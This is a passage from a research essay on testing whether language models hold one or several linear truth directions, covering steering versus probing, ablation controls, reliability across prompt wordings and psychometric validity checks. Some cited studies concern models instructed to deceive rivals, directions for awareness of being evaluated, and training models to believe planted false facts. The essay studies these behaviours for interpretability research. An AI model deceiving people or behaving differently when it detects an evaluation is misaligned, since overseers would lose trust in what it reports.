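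If so, true and false statements have the same average score along these later vectors, at least in the layer and data used to compute δ. But pushing along these vectors still changes the answers, so it is unclear what they control.

### Truth, or the word "Yes"?

A vector that only makes the model more likely to say "Yes" would satisfy both L_add and L_ablate, because adding it makes the model answer "Yes" to false statements and removing it makes the model answer "No" to true ones. L_retain might not penalise this, because few requests to summarise or rewrite a text call for a yes-or-no answer.

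Yu and colleagues also tried "true" and "false" as answers and found no significant difference. When they let the model answer with any word, it sometimes said "Sí" or "Nein". So the vectors do more than promote one English word. However, vectors that made the model more inclined to agree in general would have the same effects.

Reversing the instruction would separate the two explanations. The table shows what should happen to a false statement.

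| Instruction | Push towards "true" | Push towards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "Yes" if the statement is true | "No" becomes "Yes" | "No" becomes "Yes" |
| Answer "Yes" if the statement is false | "Yes" becomes "No" | "Yes" stays "Yes" |

All of Yu and colleagues' prompts use the first kind of instruction.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) ran a partial version of such a test. Models had to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In the main version of the game, they answered in letters whose meaning changed on every trial, so a preference for one letter couldn't be mistaken for a preference for one answer.

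Jayabahu also steered models that had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. In Qwen2.5-14B, going from a moderate negative push to a moderate positive one raised the share of truthful answers to rivals from 53% to 69% when the bit was 1, but lowered it from 19% to 11% when the bit was 0. The push favoured one answer, so testing only trials where the bit was 1 would wrongly suggest that it made the model more honest. Jayabahu notes that the model might still be using a real representation of the bit, because a push towards "the bit is 1" would produce the same pattern.

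Two other controls are easy to run. One is to reverse the push, which should reverse the effect. The other is to apply the same method to a different direction, to check that the method works. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that pushes along a correctness direction changed only a few borderline answers, and that the effect depended on the size of the push but was the same when the push was reversed. Pushes along a refusal direction did control whether the model declined to answer, so the method itself worked.

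The other control is to check the effect on words unrelated to truth. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the change in the probability of the correct answer with the change for random words of the same length, so a push that merely makes all words more or less likely doesn't count as an effect on truth.

### Reading directions and writing directions

Even with these controls, a probe direction can be the wrong one to use for an intervention. The best probe, w = Σ⁻¹δ, is suited to detecting truth, but the mean difference δ is better suited to changing an activation, because adding δ to a false statement's activation imitates the average change from false to true.

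Suppose the class averages differ by 1 in the first coordinate and by 0.1 in the second, and the noise is independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Both coordinates are equally informative, but the second has a scale ten times smaller, so the best probe multiplies it by ten, which gives the score h₁ + 10h₂. Adding the difference between the class averages, δ = (1, 0.1), raises this score by 2. Adding (0.02, 0.2), which points along the probe direction, raises it by about the same amount.

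| Quantity that later layers might use | Change after adding δ | Change after the push along w |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | 0.02 |
| h₂ | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| h₁ + 10h₂ | 2 | 2 |

Adding δ changes every weighted sum of the coordinates by exactly the average difference in that sum between true and false statements. The push along w is guaranteed to do this only to the probe's own score. If later layers rely mainly on h₁, the push along w will barely affect the answer, even though w is the best probe. If they compute the same score as the probe, w is the most effective direction for a push of a given length. Which direction steers better therefore depends on how the model uses the activation, which has to be determined by experiment.

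Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this with a family of directions that runs from one to the other:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

Here I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to the discriminant, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. They compared the directions in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering raised the likelihood of the true answer to a TruthfulQA question relative to the best false answer. They scaled each steering vector so that all directions changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

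The best probes had a λ of about one to three times the average within-class variance per coordinate, and AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference scored only 0.60 to 0.89 as a probe. Steering was strongest at a λ of 10 to 316 times that variance, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths, for both truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of the 60 combinations of depth, model and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close to the mean difference as the best probes were. Some of those 59 may be ties, in which the best probe was also the best steering direction. At the main layer, the λ ranges for probing and steering did not overlap in any of the six combinations of model and concept.

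For truthfulness, the best probe steered 21% as strongly as the mean difference, δ, in Llama, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma. Geometry explains much of this gap. Directions at the probe end of the family had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with δ, and the limit on side effects allowed pushes only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as those along δ. If only movement along δ affects the answer, the best probes should steer about 33% to 38% as strongly as δ. Llama and Qwen fell below that range, and Gemma was above it.

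The exact ratios depend on the prompt. When Sadeghi and Becker removed an instruction so that the probing and steering texts matched, the probe end in Gemma steered 30% more strongly than the mean difference, mainly because the mean difference had lost most of its effect. The best steering directions were still closer to the mean difference than the best probes were.

Jayabahu found an even sharper contrast in a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to deceive rivals. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals classified the secret bit perfectly, but pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction moved the share of truthful answers only between 37% and 52% when the bit was 1. A probe trained on allies alone ranked the rival trials almost exactly backwards, yet pushing along its direction moved that share from 16% to 93%.

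Perpendicular probes from INLP are also reading directions, so the model may use what they measure even if steering along them has little effect. Two probes can also both have strong effects without measuring separate variables. In the earlier example with one truth variable and δ = (1, 1), INLP returned (4, 1) and (−1, 4), whose cosines with δ are 0.86 and 0.51. If the model responds only to movement along δ, both probes will steer it by changing that same variable.

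### Do different steering vectors have the same effect?

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue more generally that infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect on the output, so the effect can't show which one the model itself uses.

Their proof concerns pushes small enough that the output changes in proportion to their size. Adding αv then changes the logits, the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities, by αJv, where J lists how sensitive each logit is to each coordinate. The vectors v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0 form the null space of J, and adding any of them to v leaves its effect on the logits unchanged.

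The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that a model has such a null space. J changes from prompt to prompt, so v₀ would have to lie in the null space for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the size of the null space from the directions in which activations hardly vary over 200 prompts. But 200 activations can vary around their average in at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would appear to belong to the null space however the model used them. Low variance also doesn't imply a small effect, as the second coordinate in the probe example shows. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't verify the link between variance and J.

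In their main experiment, they steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits, including formality and truthfulness, using mean differences from 50 pairs of prompts. They then added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to the steering vector and had classifiers score the new outputs. They report Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, and treat values below 0.2 as negligible. Over ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. For truthfulness, it was 0.09 in both models.

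Such values are about what chance alone would produce with 100 independent scores in each condition, so the extra vector may have had no effect, perhaps only because it was too short. The steering vector was an unscaled mean difference. If its length was 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 would turn it by less than six degrees.

Their other test added a perpendicular vector of the same length to the steering vector. This changed Qwen's logits 85% to 105% as much as steering had, and Llama's 54% to 84% as much. Venkatesh and Kurapath still count this as evidence of equivalence, because replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the logits even more. That comparison is uneven, because a random replacement typically lies √2 times as far from the steering vector as the sum does. If a model responded equally to movement in every direction, adding the perpendicular vector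 would change its logits 1/√2, or 0.71, times as much as the random replacement would. Qwen's ratios were 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, because the steering vector changed its logits more than a perpendicular vector did.

Two steered outputs could also score alike because neither vector changed the trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath compared each mean difference with the direction along which the activations varied most. They regard sentiment in Llama as their most striking case of equivalence, where the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54 but their outputs scored almost alike (d = 0.19). However, a direction of greatest variance has no natural sign, so the calculation could equally have returned the opposite vector. If steering works, opposite vectors should have opposite effects, and they can't both match the effect of the mean difference unless all three effects are close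 to zero. Comparing the steered scores with unsteered ones would show whether the vectors had any effect.

The results for truthfulness are also inconsistent. In a later test with several kinds of prompt, adding the perpendicular vector gave an effect size (d) of about 0.7 on prompts like those used to derive the steering vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to greater variance in the classifier's scores, but greater variance should normally make d smaller, because d is calculated by dividing by the standard deviation.

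A weaker version of their claim is still right: we can't identify a unique vector from one effect on behaviour, much as we can't identify a unique factor from a well-fitting factor model. But perpendicular components can still affect the output. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) argues that they make a concept appear at lower steering strengths and make the output incoherent sooner.

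### Spillover and interaction

If two directions did entirely separate work, pushing an activation along one would not change the behaviour the other controls. Mueller and colleagues measured how far features that each respond to a single concept fall short of this. They took the features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. They defined a feature's selectivity as its effect on its own concept divided by the sum of its effects on all unrelated concepts.

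Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across two small models and several kinds of autoencoder. Each feature could affect seven to nine unrelated values, such as "past tense" or "science". At a selectivity of 0.25, a typical unrelated value therefore changed about half as much as the intended one. Each push was five times the feature's highest activation in the training data, so weaker pushes might affect unrelated values less.

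Mueller and colleagues also pushed two features at once. The combined effect almost exactly equalled the sum of the separate effects, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00. The features didn't interact, yet each affected several concepts, so a lack of interaction isn't evidence of separate functions. Being perpendicular isn't evidence either, because *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) shows that perpendicular directions need not be independent under intervention.

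Directions in different layers can interact strongly. Ahmad and colleagues had four models judge whether statements were true, and found that one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They then examined 81 directions that these neurons could influence, all of which promote or suppress words for truth or falsehood. The contribution of 68 of them changed in proportion to the signal in the main neurons:

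contribution = own part + γ × dose

For 52 of them, γ was negative, meaning they worked against the main neurons. One such direction in Qwen2.5-7B normally reduced the correct verdict's lead by 5.7, but increased it by 8.7 after a strong enough reversal of the main neurons. An ablation in the normal model and one after the reversal would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about what that direction does.

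### What a test of separate function needs

Two variables could exist despite spillover, but measuring only one behaviour can't show that they do. A better test would push along at least two directions and measure at least two behaviours that might depend on truth, such as judging statements and recalling facts. The table gives invented results for directions A and B.

| Case | Push | Effect on judging | Effect on recall |
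|---|---|---|---|
| One variable | A | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| One variable | B | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Two variables | A | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Two variables | B | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If both pushes act through one variable, their effects must be proportional, so the products across the diagonals are equal, as in the first case, where 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.5 × 0.6. In the second case the products are 0.8 and 0.1, so one variable can't explain the effects. This is the check Spearman used on correlations, applied here to interventions.

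When effects add up, as they did for Mueller and colleagues, the second case also makes it possible to change judging without changing recall. Pushing by A and subtracting 0.625 of B changes judging by 0.875 and leaves recall unchanged. With only one variable, any combination that cancels one effect also cancels the other. Yu and colleagues measured only yes-or-no answers, and Ying and colleagues measured only recall when they steered along general and specific directions, so neither experiment could distinguish the two cases.

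Even unequal products wouldn't prove that both variables concern truth, since one might be an inclination to agree. The test should therefore include reversed answer instructions and use writing directions that change one candidate at a time. To get a direction for association, a researcher could average "Paris is in France" with "Paris is not in France", then subtract the average of "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in Japan". Each average includes one true statement and one negated statement, so truth and negation are balanced. The pushes should be no larger than the natural difference between statements, and random directions with the same side effects would show how large an effect to expect by chance.

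If the researcher uses ablation instead, a lack of effect means little unless the ablation removed the information. Jayabahu removed a truth direction from a deceptive model and saw no change in behaviour, but a new probe could still recover the bit perfectly.

The comparison between directions also needs its own statistical test. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied directions that predict whether a model will abandon a correct answer when a user objects. Ablating one in Qwen2.5-7B reduced such reversals by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 8.3. Abl
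ation had no detectable effect in Llama-3.1-8B, where the direction had also predicted reversals better than a shuffled-label baseline, or in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the direction had failed the probing test. They conclude that probe quality predicts causal relevance. But the interval for the failed direction ran from a reduction of 5.9 points to an increase of 2.1, so its effect could have been as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B.

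## How can we tell whether each direction measures something different?

Two truth directions may differ because they measure different variables, because a researcher worded two sets of prompts differently, or because one probe picked up something unrelated to truth. Psychologists use two standards to separate these cases. A measure is reliable if its results stay the same when something irrelevant changes, and valid if it measures what its name suggests.

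### Does a direction survive a change of wording?

A model computes the same activations every time it processes the same text, so repeating a measurement exactly reveals little about its reliability. A better check is to compare results from prompts that should be interchangeable, which psychologists call parallel forms. Models often answer such prompts inconsistently. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) reviews cases where trivial changes, such as new labels for the answer options, made models change their answers more than 70% of the time.

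Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, ran the check on directions for a model's awareness that it is being evaluated, not for truth. Researchers usually look for this awareness by taking the difference between the model's mean activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and on prompts that describe ordinary use. Noël wrote six prompts of each kind, paired them in all 36 ways, and put the same tasks after every prompt.

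Two directions from the same pair of wordings but different halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs of wordings had an average cosine of only 0.37, and that average was raised somewhat because some of the pairs shared a wording. Noël estimated that 27% of the directions' variance was common to all wordings, 40% was specific to the announcement and 32% was specific to the description of ordinary use. Two directions with neither wording in common should therefore have a cosine of about 0.27.

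Averaging over wordings helps, because the specific parts partly cancel. If single directions have a cosine of r with each other, averages of k directions have a cosine of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Psychologists use this formula, named after Spearman and William Brown, to predict how much lengthening a test improves its reliability. With r = 0.27, we would need about eleven pairs of wordings to reach a reliability of 0.8.

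Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, deals with several irrelevant choices at once. It splits the variance of a score into a part due to the thing being measured, a part due to each choice, and parts due to their interactions. Noël applied it to the scores that researchers report for whole models, which record how well a direction separates test prompts from ordinary ones at the best layer. In four Qwen2.5 models, differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance. The theory then gives a coefficient for how well the scores rank the models:

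G = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × wording)/k + σ²(model × items)/n + σ²(rest)/kn]

Here k is the number of wordings and n is the number of sets of test items. The model × wording term is large if different wordings rank the models differently. G is 1 if the ranking never depends on the choice of wording or test items, and psychologists often ask for at least 0.8.

With one wording and one set of items, G was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, but unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54. Depending on the wording, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, so a researcher could have concluded that awareness rises with size or that it falls. Noël estimates that a fair comparison needs about nine wordings if models differ as much as published scores suggest. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from four models. In two other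 model series, G for a single wording was sometimes higher, but never above 0.27.

### What carries over to truth

Researchers also build many truth directions from mean differences, as Noël points out, so the same problem can arise. But the numbers don't apply directly to truth directions.

First, the 0.9995 depends on how Noël built the prompts. Every task followed the same announcement, so a single task was enough to recover almost the whole direction. In a truth dataset, the statements differ between the true and false sets, and the choice of statements matters much more. For example, correctness directions computed from fifty questions had estimated reliabilities as low as 0.35.

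The second is that the 0.8% applies to comparisons between models, whereas a claim about several truth directions usually compares kinds of truth within one model. Kinds of truth then replace models in the formula, and the directions must differ more between kinds than between wordings of the same kind. For example, if the directions for arithmetic and geography have a cosine of 0.3, but so do the directions from two wordings of the geography statements, the first cosine is no evidence that arithmetic has its own kind of truth. The cosine between wordings can be close to zero, as it was when Poulis and colleagues put a question in front of the same city statements.

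Poor reliability also limits validity through the attenuation Spearman described. If the reliability is 0.27, a direction from one pair of wordings has a cosine of only √0.27 ≈ 0.52 with the part that all wordings share.

High reliability doesn't guarantee validity. A researcher could average over a hundred wordings of affirmative city statements and get a very stable direction that measures association rather than truth.

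### Equally accurate scores can measure different things

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that a valid measure needs two kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence shows that the measure agrees with other measures of the same thing. Discriminant evidence shows that the measure doesn't change when something other than its target does.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, uses a small example to show why accuracy can't supply the second kind. T is 1 if the target is present and 0 otherwise. N is defined the same way for a nuisance, another property that may accompany the target. Klein compares the scores T and T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1. In the table, the target is truth, the nuisance is plausibility and α is 0.6.

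| Statement | T | N | Score T | Score T + 0.6N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Reno is farther west than Los Angeles | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Paris is in Japan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank every true statement above every false one, so both have an AUROC of 1. But only the second score changes when a statement becomes more plausible without becoming true.

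Klein then measured how much real probes differ in this way. One dataset, CEBaB, contains restaurant reviews. The target was the reviewer's opinion of the service, and the nuisance was the opinion of the food. Klein trained many probes on reviews in which the two opinions agreed 90% of the time, and kept those whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's. People had rewritten some reviews to change only the opinion of the food, so Klein could measure how far each rewrite moved the service score. A value of 0 means the score didn't move, and 1 means it moved as much as it does when the opinion of the service really changes.

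| Target | Nuisance | Movement in Qwen2.5-7B | Movement in Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of service (CEBaB) | Opinion of food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse (biographies) | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | First person ("I", "my") | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative product review | Negation ("not", "never") | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

For the biographies in Qwen, 65 probes were equivalent to the best one, which had an AUROC of 0.998, but changing the person's gender moved some probes' scores more than four times as far as others. Convergent evidence didn't help to choose between probes either, because all the most accurate service probes responded fully to a rewritten opinion of the service, whether or not they also responded to the food.

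Most of this sensitivity came from the training data. Reviewers use the first person about equally often in positive and negative reviews, but the probes learned to rely on it when Klein selected training reviews in which it coincided with a negative opinion. With balanced training data, the average effect nearly disappeared in three of the four settings. The effect was still as high as 0.28 for some restaurant probes, probably because the directions for service and food were similar, with cosines of 0.65 to 0.83.

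So two truth directions can differ because their training sets contained different nuisances. Before comparing the directions, researchers should balance both sets for the most likely nuisances. An easier remedy is to pick the probe that does best on statements where the nuisance predicts the wrong label, such as surprising facts and common misconceptions. Klein tried this on the biographies in Qwen, and the average movement fell from 0.22 to 0.13. When the candidates also included probes from which Klein had erased gender, it fell to 0.03, and the AUROC dropped by only 0.002.

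Editing only the nuisance is difficult. Klein used two language models to reject faulty edits and tested the models by planting known errors. Together, they accepted at most 8% of edits that reversed the opinion or changed the occupation, but 52% to 88% of edits that changed a minor fact. Missing these minor changes may be acceptable for restaurant reviews, but they can make a true statement false, so researchers studying truth would need a stricter check.

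Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, found an extreme case in a network that classifies images. For example, they trained a probe to detect horses and collected fifty images without horses that it classified as containing them. They trained a second probe to separate these errors from other images without horses. Across 148 concepts, these second probes were trained without any examples of the concept, yet they recognised it with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. One could do the same with false statements that a truth probe classifies as true, but the result would be ambiguous because the model might also represent some of those statements as true, in which case the second probe would have found the right variable.

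Discriminant tests can also support a probe. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested whether probes for grammar were instead detecting odd sentences in general. A probe that detects oddness should fail on implausible sentences, because even the grammatical ones are odd. The grammar probes did only slightly worse on implausible sentences than on plausible ones, so they probably track grammar.

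### A table of traits and methods

Campbell and Fiske combined both kinds of evidence in a multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations between several traits, each measured by several methods. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which adapts the approach to 56 benchmarks, explains how to read it. Measures of the same trait should correlate strongly even if the methods differ, and more strongly than measures of different traits do. If different traits correlate mainly when they share a method, the method is producing the correlation.

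*EviDial* (2026) used five protocols to judge whether there was enough evidence to assess nine symptoms of depression. Judgments of the same symptom under different protocols had an average correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.31 for different symptoms under the same protocol. Subtracting each participant's average lowered these figures to 0.62 and −0.07, so part of the original agreement reflected differences between participants that affected all symptoms. A similar correction for truth probes would subtract each topic's average score. Such correlations don't establish validity by themselves, according to *EviDial*.

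To apply the table to truth directions, a researcher needs two candidates with different definitions. Truth in the real world and truth within a story are a good pair. Philip K. Dick's novel *The Man in the High Castle* is set in a world where Germany won the Second World War. After a summary of the novel, "Germany lost the war" is true in the world and false in the story, while "Berlin is in Germany" is true in both. The table would also include three nuisances:

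- **Plausibility.** Both true and false statements should include some that sound likely and some that don't.
- **Agreement with the user.** The user says beforehand that the statement is right in half of the prompts and wrong in the other half.
- **Answer word.** Half of the prompts use the reversed instruction, with "Yes" for false statements.

These five properties have 32 combinations. If each combination appears equally often in the test set, the properties are uncorrelated, so any correlation between probes for different properties must come from the model or the probes.

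Agreement between two methods is informative only if the methods are different enough. A mean difference and a logistic regression trained on the same sentences are both affected by any quirks of those sentences. Some formulas also give nearly the same results. Bao and colleagues left out the probe that Bürger and colleagues designed for general truth, partly because its outputs resembled those of a mean-difference probe. A better comparison would be between a mean difference computed from bare statements about some topics and a logistic regression trained on questions about others.

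The next table gives the expected correlations between scores for a simple example in which 70% of each score's variance comes from its target, 10% from its method and 20% from neither. A is the probe for truth in the world, and B is the probe for truth in the story.

| Scores compared | A and B measure separate truth variables | A and B measure the same variable | B actually measures plausibility |
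|---|---|---|---|
| A by two methods | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B by two methods | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A and B by the same method | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A and B by different methods | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| B and plausibility by different methods | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

If the values in the first two rows were low, the directions would be too unreliable to compare. Without the last row, a plausibility direction would look like a second truth direction.

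This test works less well for perpendicular directions from a search such as INLP, because all of them come from the same labels. In the earlier example with a single truth variable, the search returned (4, 1) and then (−1, 4). Their scores correlate at 0.33 among true statements and among false ones, and a second search on similar data would find both directions again. Each direction's scores would therefore correlate much more with those from its repeat than with those from the other direction, as they would if there were two truth variables. But the two sets of scores differ only in how they weight the noise, which in a real model might be the topic. The table can support a claim about two truth variables only if the researcher specifies how the variables differ.

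To balance plausibility, researchers should probably use a model's probabilities rather than its ratings. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models to believe 24 false facts and tried to predict which ones the models would accept. Asking the original model to rate each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted this rather poorly. The probabilities that the model gave to the false answers in multiple-choice questions predicted it much better, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures.

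### Control tasks

A probe may also succeed by memorising its training data. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this with probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. Their control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "walk" might always count as an adjective. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, and found that linear probes were more selective than nonlinear ones of similar accuracy.

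Two later papers showed that the difference is hard to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a list of words and their labels solves the control task for every word in the training data. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when a model with random weights replaced the trained one. Accuracy on the control task therefore depends on both the probe and how easily one can identify words from the activations.

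A researcher could give each city a random label, train a probe to predict those labels, and test it on new sentences about the same cities. High accuracy would mean that a truth probe might also be recognising cities. This control adds little if the truth probe already works on cities that were not in its training data.

A probe that scores T + 0.6N would do perfectly on truth and no better than chance on random labels for new statements, so it would look highly selective while also responding to plausibility. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore gives high selectivity too much weight when it treats it as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the target.

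Random labels are more useful as a baseline for the score itself. Noël rebuilt a published direction for evaluation awareness after randomly swapping the labels within pairs of prompts. These directions should contain no information about evaluation, but they still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. One reason is that the score came from the best layer. Another is that the test prompts differed greatly in style, and a classifier using only their words reached an AUROC of 0.993.

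### Boxes with known dimensions

A method for finding hidden variables is hard to judge when nobody knows the right answer. Thurstone avoided this problem by testing whether factor analysis could recover the length, width and height of twenty boxes whose dimensions he knew. He gave it twenty quantities computed from those dimensions, such as the square or logarithm of one dimension and the sum of two squares. The initial factors matched none of the three dimensions. After he rotated the axes to simple structure, the factors clearly corresponded to length, width and height.

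The marketing researcher Armstrong (1967) used boxes to argue the opposite in *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis*. His fictional analyst, Tom Swift, measures 63 metal boxes in eleven ways, including volume, weight and surface area. All eleven measures depend on five properties: length, width, thickness, density and cost per pound. Swift's analysis explains 90.7% of the variance with three uncorrelated factors, which he names compactness, intensity and shortness. These factors fit the data well, but they don't match the five underlying properties.

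Swift also finds a correlation of 0.97 between volume and surface area, and might conclude that they are the same thing. Armstrong replies that a very thin box can have the same surface area as a cube but much less volume. Swift's sample contained no such boxes. Similarly, truth and association look identical in a dataset without negated statements.

In *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, Preacher and MacCallum (2003) blamed Swift's choices instead of factor analysis. He had extracted too few factors and forced them to be uncorrelated, although wide boxes in his sample also tended to be thick. Preacher and MacCallum reanalysed a reconstruction of the data with four factors that could correlate. Three matched thickness, width and length, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.65 between them, and the fourth combined density and cost. This was much better, but the method still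 found only four factors for the five variables, which they attributed to the small number of measures that depended on density or cost.

Both sides could settle their argument with numbers because they knew what was in the boxes. Researchers can do the same for truth directions by extending the null test described earlier, which adds one simulated truth variable to a model's real noise. If they also add two simulated variables, with directions, strengths and correlations they choose, they can check whether the search finds two.

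A single successful demonstration would prove little. *Evaluation of factor analytic research procedures by means of simulated correlation matrices* notes that Thurstone's boxes, and later studies of balls and cups of coffee, were each a single demonstration. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) sets a better standard. To test a method for splitting word representations into components, it built artificial representations with components of known size 252,000 times. When one component was absent, the method wrongly detected it in 5% of runs. When that component made up 3% of the total, the method detected it every time, with a median size estimate of 3.2%.

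Counting the directions that INLP finds would fail such a test, because INLP can return two directions for a single variable or merge two variables into one direction. Accuracy would also fail. Klein built artificial activations from a target variable, a nuisance variable and noise, then gradually reduced the angle between the two variables' directions. Even with balanced training data, the standard probes' sensitivity to the nuisance variable rose by more than 0.8 on the scale described above, while their AUROC changed by at most 0.03.

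Artificial activations can't show how a model would naturally represent two variables, but training the model on a false fact, as in *Believe It or Not*, comes closer. If the training works, the model believes something false, which separates truth from the model's belief. However, plausible falsehoods are easier to plant, so the ones the model believes will also tend to be plausible. Each one should be compared with an equally plausible falsehood that the model was never taught.

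### Cost, and whether psychologists' standards fit

Computing time is a weak reason to skip these tests. Noël's main experiments on ten models took about six hours on a single consumer graphics card. With fifty statements for each of the 32 combinations, the test set would need 1,600 prompts, or 16,000 if each statement were worded ten ways. Writing and checking the statements would take longer than running them. In Klein's restaurant data, people wrote the edits meant to change the opinion of the food, and both judges accepted only 41% of them.

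A more serious objection is that psychologists developed these standards for people. Lin warns that a test validated on people doesn't remain valid for a language model. A model may consistently agree with "I worry about the future" without having anything like anxiety. This problem affects truth probes less, because researchers can label a statement true or false without assuming that the model has a human-like mind. But it applies again if they call a probe's score a belief.

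*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) gives a reason to study correlations even though researchers can also look inside a language model. The paper compares several views of validity. On Borsboom's view, a measure is valid only if the variable exists and causes the scores. Cronbach and Meehl instead defined a variable by its expected relations to other variables, and tested whether the scores showed those relations. Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's view for abilities such as reasoning, because interpretability research has so far mostly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviours.

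Borsboom's standard is more realistic for truth than for reasoning, because truth is a narrower target. But researchers can't tell what to call a variable just by intervening on it. They also have to know which properties of a statement change the score and which don't.

When a probe fails a discriminant test, researchers need interventions to find out why. If a truth score rises with plausibility, for example, the probe may have mixed the two, or the model itself may use a variable that combines them, in which case an accurate probe should respond to both. Comparing methods gives a first indication of which explanation is right. Klein's equally accurate probes differed greatly in their sensitivity to the nuisance variable, so much of the mixing must have come from the probes. If many different methods instead found the same mixture of truth and plausibility, the model would be the more likely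 source, and researchers could test this by changing the activations along that mixture.
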